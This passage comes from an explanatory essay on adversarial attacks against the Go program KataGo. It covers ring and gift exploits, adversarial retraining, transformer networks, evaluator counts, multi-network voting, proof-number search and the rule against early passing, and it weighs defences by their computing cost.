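Retraining on rings did not fix flaws unrelated to rings. The gift attack on the December 2023 network exploits one such flaw, and Tseng and colleagues trained its adversary with 6% of the computing that KataGo had used.

KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a position where it would normally recapture one. The superko rule, which forbids a move that repeats an earlier whole-board position, makes the recapture illegal. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life.

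KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids, so its input contains the necessary information. But when KataGo's developer checked the network's raw outputs for these positions, changing the superko rule did not change the predictions. He guesses that the network overgeneralises, because which superko rule applies almost never matters and the same shape is usually harmless in ordinary games. Neither the value head nor the policy head detects the danger, although it is only two or three moves ahead.

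In February 2024, the developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. The May 2024 network in the table above was trained on them but still lost most of its games against a new ring attack.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried to anticipate new attacks by training the June 2022 network and the original adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the network played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the updated network.

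Each new network quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary used to train it. It rarely reached 100%, although the adversary's general play was weak. The final adversary won 59% of its games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training that adversary used 26% as much computing as training the network.

The researchers also trained a separate adversary that had played no part in the nine rounds. It started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings, and it found its own ring attack. After training with about 5% as much computing as the defended network, it won 81% of its games at 512 visits.

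At 4,096 visits, however, it won only 4%, and further training did not help. The original adversary had improved rapidly against longer searches once it could beat short ones, so nine rounds of defence made new attacks harder to extend to longer searches. This is the best evidence that retraining can restore some of the value of a long search. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. The defended network also became worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the June 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits, a deficit of about 115 Elo points.

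Tseng and colleagues define a program's robustness as the least computing needed to train an opponent that beats it at a given rate. For a win rate of one half, this can't exceed the computing used to train the program itself, because a copy of the program wins half its games against the original. The attacks on retrained KataGo networks that still worked at 4,096 visits took between 9% and 26% of that amount to train. These figures are upper limits on robustness, since a better method of attack might need less computing.

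The researchers still think that retraining could work with a much larger collection of attacks, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little training. They suggest finding faster ways to produce attacks, since that was the bottleneck.

### Networks that see the whole board

A convolutional network passes information across the board a few points per layer, which is one suspected cause of the ring error. In a transformer, each point can use information from every other point within a single layer. KataGo's network already had a simpler way of summarising the whole board in one layer, but it still made the error.

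Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutions with a 16-layer vision transformer and trained it by self-play for 563 days of V100 computing. They estimate that it plays at the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 more days of training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

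This result shows that the flaw does not require convolutions. It is weaker evidence about what transformers could achieve, since KataGo's June 2022 network had trained for nearly 40 times as long. The researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the error.

Ju, Wu and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They compared two ten-block networks, one using only convolutions and the other with three blocks replaced by transformer blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong human players on an online server. Each network then played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions with rings, taken from that adversary's games. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of these games, and the mixed network lost 23.9%.

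The mixed network clearly evaluates rings better. But it played against the existing adversary, and nobody trained a new one against it. KataGo's retrained networks also looked safe against the original adversary until somebody trained a new one against them. The mixed network's games started with a ring already on the board, so they don't show whether an opponent could have created one.

The convolutional network never trained by self-play, which Tseng and colleagues suspect of causing the flaw, but it still lost most of its games. Rings are probably rare in human games too, so the lack of examples may matter more than how the games were produced.

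The published attacks all targeted KataGo networks from May 2024 or earlier, and KataGo has changed a good deal since. According to KataGo's training site, the public training run that began in November 2020 was still active in April 2026 and had produced about 95 million games. That month it began using a much larger network from outside contributors for self-play. Later in 2026, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, KataGo released a major new design based on transformers. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, switched to the new network and reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no figures. There seems to be no published test of a newly trained adversary against the 2026 networks. They may well resist rings better, but strength in ordinary games is weak evidence of that.

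Changing the architecture may lower the chance of failure and raise the cost of an attack, but the program still has only one network.

### Counting evaluators instead of leaves

If a program used several networks as evaluators, it could label each leaf with the evaluator that scored it and assume that a failed evaluator can give its leaves any value. The evaluator count would then be the smallest number of evaluators whose failure could change the program's move. This measure is an illustration, and no published game program seems to use it.

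In the worked tree, the program prefers A, worth 0.7, to B, worth 0.3. Two leaf-disjoint strategies support A, so give each strategy its own evaluator:

- Evaluator X scores the 0.8 after A1 and the 0.7 after A2.
- Evaluator Y scores the 0.7 after A1 and the 0.65 after A2.
- X also scores the spare 0.6 after A1, and B's leaves worth 0.4 and 0.7.
- Y also scores B's leaf worth 0.3.

B's leaves matter because a failed evaluator could also inflate B's value. If X scored both the 0.4 and the 0.3, its failure alone could raise B to 0.7 while A fell to 0.65, and the program would switch to B.

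We can find the evaluator count by taking each possible set of failed evaluators, setting their leaves to 0 under A and 1 under B, and recomputing the values of the two moves. Setting the leaves this way gives the worst case, because raising a leaf never lowers a minimax value. The table shows the results for the assignment above and for the same assignment with the 0.65 leaf after A2 also assigned to X.

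| Evaluators that fail | One evaluator per strategy | X scores both leaves after A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A 0.7, B 0.3 | A 0.7, B 0.3 |
| X only | A 0.65, B 0.3 | A 0, B 0.3 |
| Y only | A 0.7, B 0.4 | A 0.7, B 0.4 |
| Both | A 0, B 1 | A 0, B 1 |

With one evaluator per strategy, both evaluators must fail before the program switches to B, so the evaluator count is 2. Moving one leaf from Y to X reduces that count to 1, because the opponent can then choose A2, where X alone evaluates the program's answers. The decision count is 2 in both cases, since the tree and its values are the same.

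The evaluator count can't exceed the decision count, because spoiling a set of leaves takes at most one evaluator per leaf. It also can't exceed the number of evaluators in use. With a single network and no proved results, it is always 1, as the third view implies, whether the search has 4,096 leaves or a billion.

Finding the evaluator count is closely related to the minimum label cut problem in graph theory. Each link in a network has a label, and the task is to find the fewest labels whose links, when all removed, separate two given points. In the earlier picture of water pipes, this is the smallest number of manufacturers whose pipes would all have to fail to stop the flow. The problem is hard in general, and finding the evaluator count on game trees is hard too. If the program has many moves with two replies each, and different evaluators score the two replies, this is the vertex cover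 problem again, with evaluators in place of repeated positions.

In practice the difficulty hardly matters, because a program would have only a few evaluators. Ten evaluators can fail in 1,023 combinations, and checking each one requires backing the values up the tree once, with no new network evaluations.

The evaluator count gives the same kind of guarantee as the decision count. If fewer evaluators than the count have made any mistake in the tree, the move is right. But every evaluator makes some mistakes in a large tree, so this condition almost never holds. A more realistic requirement is that the move stays right when one evaluator fails completely and the others make a few scattered errors. The worked tree doesn't meet this requirement. Once X has failed, A depends on two leaves that Y scored, and one more mistake at the leaf after A2 brings A down.

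### Splitting the leaves or voting on them

A search could aim for a high evaluator count without extra evaluations. Controlled Conspiracy Number Search already sets how many disjoint strategies each part of the tree must supply. A variant could require one strategy that evaluator X scores throughout and another that evaluator Y scores throughout. Where the program has only one good answer, both evaluators would have to score the same line.

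Splitting the leaves among several networks works much less well in programs that average leaf values. Suppose A's leaves average 0.6 and B's average 0.5, and two networks each score half the leaves under both moves. A failure in one network can lower A's average to 0.3 and raise B's to 0.75. With *m* networks sharing the leaves equally, one failure can shift the comparison by (0.6 + 0.5)/*m*, which is less than the gap of 0.1 only if *m* is at least 12.

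For such programs it would be better to have three networks score every leaf and use the middle value, which is N-version voting applied to leaves. Two networks would then have to be wrong about the same leaf to corrupt it. Each leaf would take three times as much computing. KataGo's training site estimates that each doubling of speed is worth about 150 to 250 Elo points, so running at a third of the speed would lose roughly 240 to 400 points.

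Whether a second network is worth using depends on whether the networks fail in the same positions. Suppose X and Y each have a blind spot covering 1% of root positions, and ten strategies rely on each network. If the blind spots are independent, the program fails in about 0.01% of positions. If half of each lies inside the other, it fails in 0.5%. If they coincide, it fails in 1%, the same rate as with one network.

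Small quirks probably cause different networks to fail on different positions. According to the release notes for KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, a version trained further on small boards, it has "randomly different blind spots and quirks" from the main network. It is stronger on 9 × 9 boards overall but probably evaluates a small share of positions less accurately. Comparing the evaluations of two such networks might reveal these mistakes.

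Rings are different, because separately developed Go programs share the flaw. Newer networks may not be very independent either. The strong network that KataGo's training site added in March 2026 came from an outside researcher, but it had trained mostly on KataGo's public data. If three networks learned from the same games, in which rings are rare, they could easily vote unanimously for the wrong evaluation.

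An attacker would then need one position that several networks all misjudge. This could make an attack considerably harder for scattered quirks. It might add little difficulty for rings, since the adversary trained only against KataGo already won some games against other programs. Nobody has measured how much harder it is to train an adversary against a program that uses several networks in this way.

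### Leaves that cannot be wrong

A leaf whose value has been proved can't join a conspiracy, however many flaws the evaluators share. Proof-number search, which Victor Allis and his colleagues described in 1994, relies only on such leaves. It searches for the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether move A wins by force, and gives each position two numbers. The proof number is the smallest number of unresolved leaves that must turn out to be wins to prove the position won. The disproof number is the smallest number that must turn out not to be wins to prove the position isn't won.

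Every unresolved leaf starts with 1 for both. At the program's turns, one winning move is enough, so the proof number is the smallest among the moves and the disproof number is their sum. At the opponent's turns the two rules swap. Ignoring the estimates, the worked tree has these numbers:

| Position | Side to move | Proof number | Disproof number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Program | 1 | 3 |
| A2 | Program | 1 | 2 |
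| A | Opponent | 2 | 2 |

A's disproof number equals its conspiracy number at the threshold of 0.5, because both are computed by the same rule and all five of A's leaves meet that threshold. McAllester's procedure stops when the count is high enough, whereas proof-number search continues until either the proof number or the disproof number is infinite.

The search goes from A to A2, the reply with the lowest disproof number, and expands a leaf there. Suppose it finds a forced win below the leaf worth 0.7. That leaf's disproof number becomes infinite, and so does A2's, because the program can always choose the winning line. A's disproof number rises to 3. If the search then proves a win for any one leaf after A1, A is a proved win.

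One proved win after A2 also raises the decision count from 2 to 3, because an error now has to affect all three leaves after A1. The evaluator count returns to 2 if X scored both leaves after A2. If one network scored everything, it stays at 1, because that network could misjudge all the leaves after A1. The evaluator count becomes infinite only when the program has a proved answer to every reply, which amounts to proving the move.

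Proof-number search played an important part in solving checkers. In 2007, after work that began in 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They had computed the exact result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions. A proof-number search chose which earlier positions to work on next, until the proof connected the opening to those results. Estimates from their playing program, Chinook, helped guide the work. A bad estimate could waste time but could not make the final result wrong, because every leaf of the finished proof was exact.

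Go is far from being solved. Wu says in the Go Magic interview that the largest board with a rigorous solution is 5 × 5, or possibly 5 × 6, and that a proof for 7 × 7 is probably beyond any existing computer. He has built an opening book for 9 × 9 with a version of KataGo trained for that size, but many of its side lines have win rates around 70%, whereas in a solved game every position would be a certain win, loss or draw.

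On a full board, a program is therefore likely to find proofs only near the end of the game or for narrow questions. Elsewhere, protection depends on how many of the opponent's replies have a proved answer, and an attacker would aim for positions where some reply has none.

### The rule against early passing

The patch that stopped the passing exploit relied on a narrow kind of proof. A group of stones is pass-alive if the opponent could never capture it, even if its owner passed on every turn. A program can prove this from the board without using its network. The attack's developers wrote the patch, which let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lay inside its own pass-alive territory.

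The rule removed a class of errors from play, even though the network could still misjudge whether passing was safe. Training the same exploit further could not have helped the adversary, because the move it depended on was no longer available. This is a stronger defence than KataGo's retraining on rings, and *Adversarial policies in Go* contrasts the two in the same way.

The patch also had little effect on KataGo's playing strength. Against the unpatched version, the patched KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 when both searched 2,048 positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* calls the two about equally strong, although the patched version probably lost around 30 Elo points.

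The rule gave no protection against other flaws, as the ring attack showed. But it raised the computing needed for a successful attack about eightfold, from 20.4 V100 days for the passing adversary to 164 for the first adversary to beat the patched KataGo without search.

Nobody has found an equally simple rule for rings. Whether a ring survives can depend on a race to fill liberties, on threats elsewhere on the board and on several groups at once, so no quick check settles every case. Many positions in the attacks are simple for people, though. Tseng and colleagues note that an amateur could have defended against the ring attacks they illustrate by capturing the adversary's small group, which is trapped inside the ring with few liberties.

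That suggests using proof-number search on a narrower question. Whenever a large group closes into a ring, the program could try to prove whether the opponent can capture it, considering only moves near the groups involved. If the solver found a forced capture, the program could replace the network's value with the proved one at every leaf where the same capture works. One proof could then correct thousands of leaves that a single flaw had spoiled.

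This defence is untested and has obvious gaps. A local proof can fail when the defender must answer a threat elsewhere, and such threats are common in Go. The solver would also need a time limit, and an attacker could build rings that take longer than that to resolve, much as the original adversary learned to delay its captures when KataGo searched for longer.
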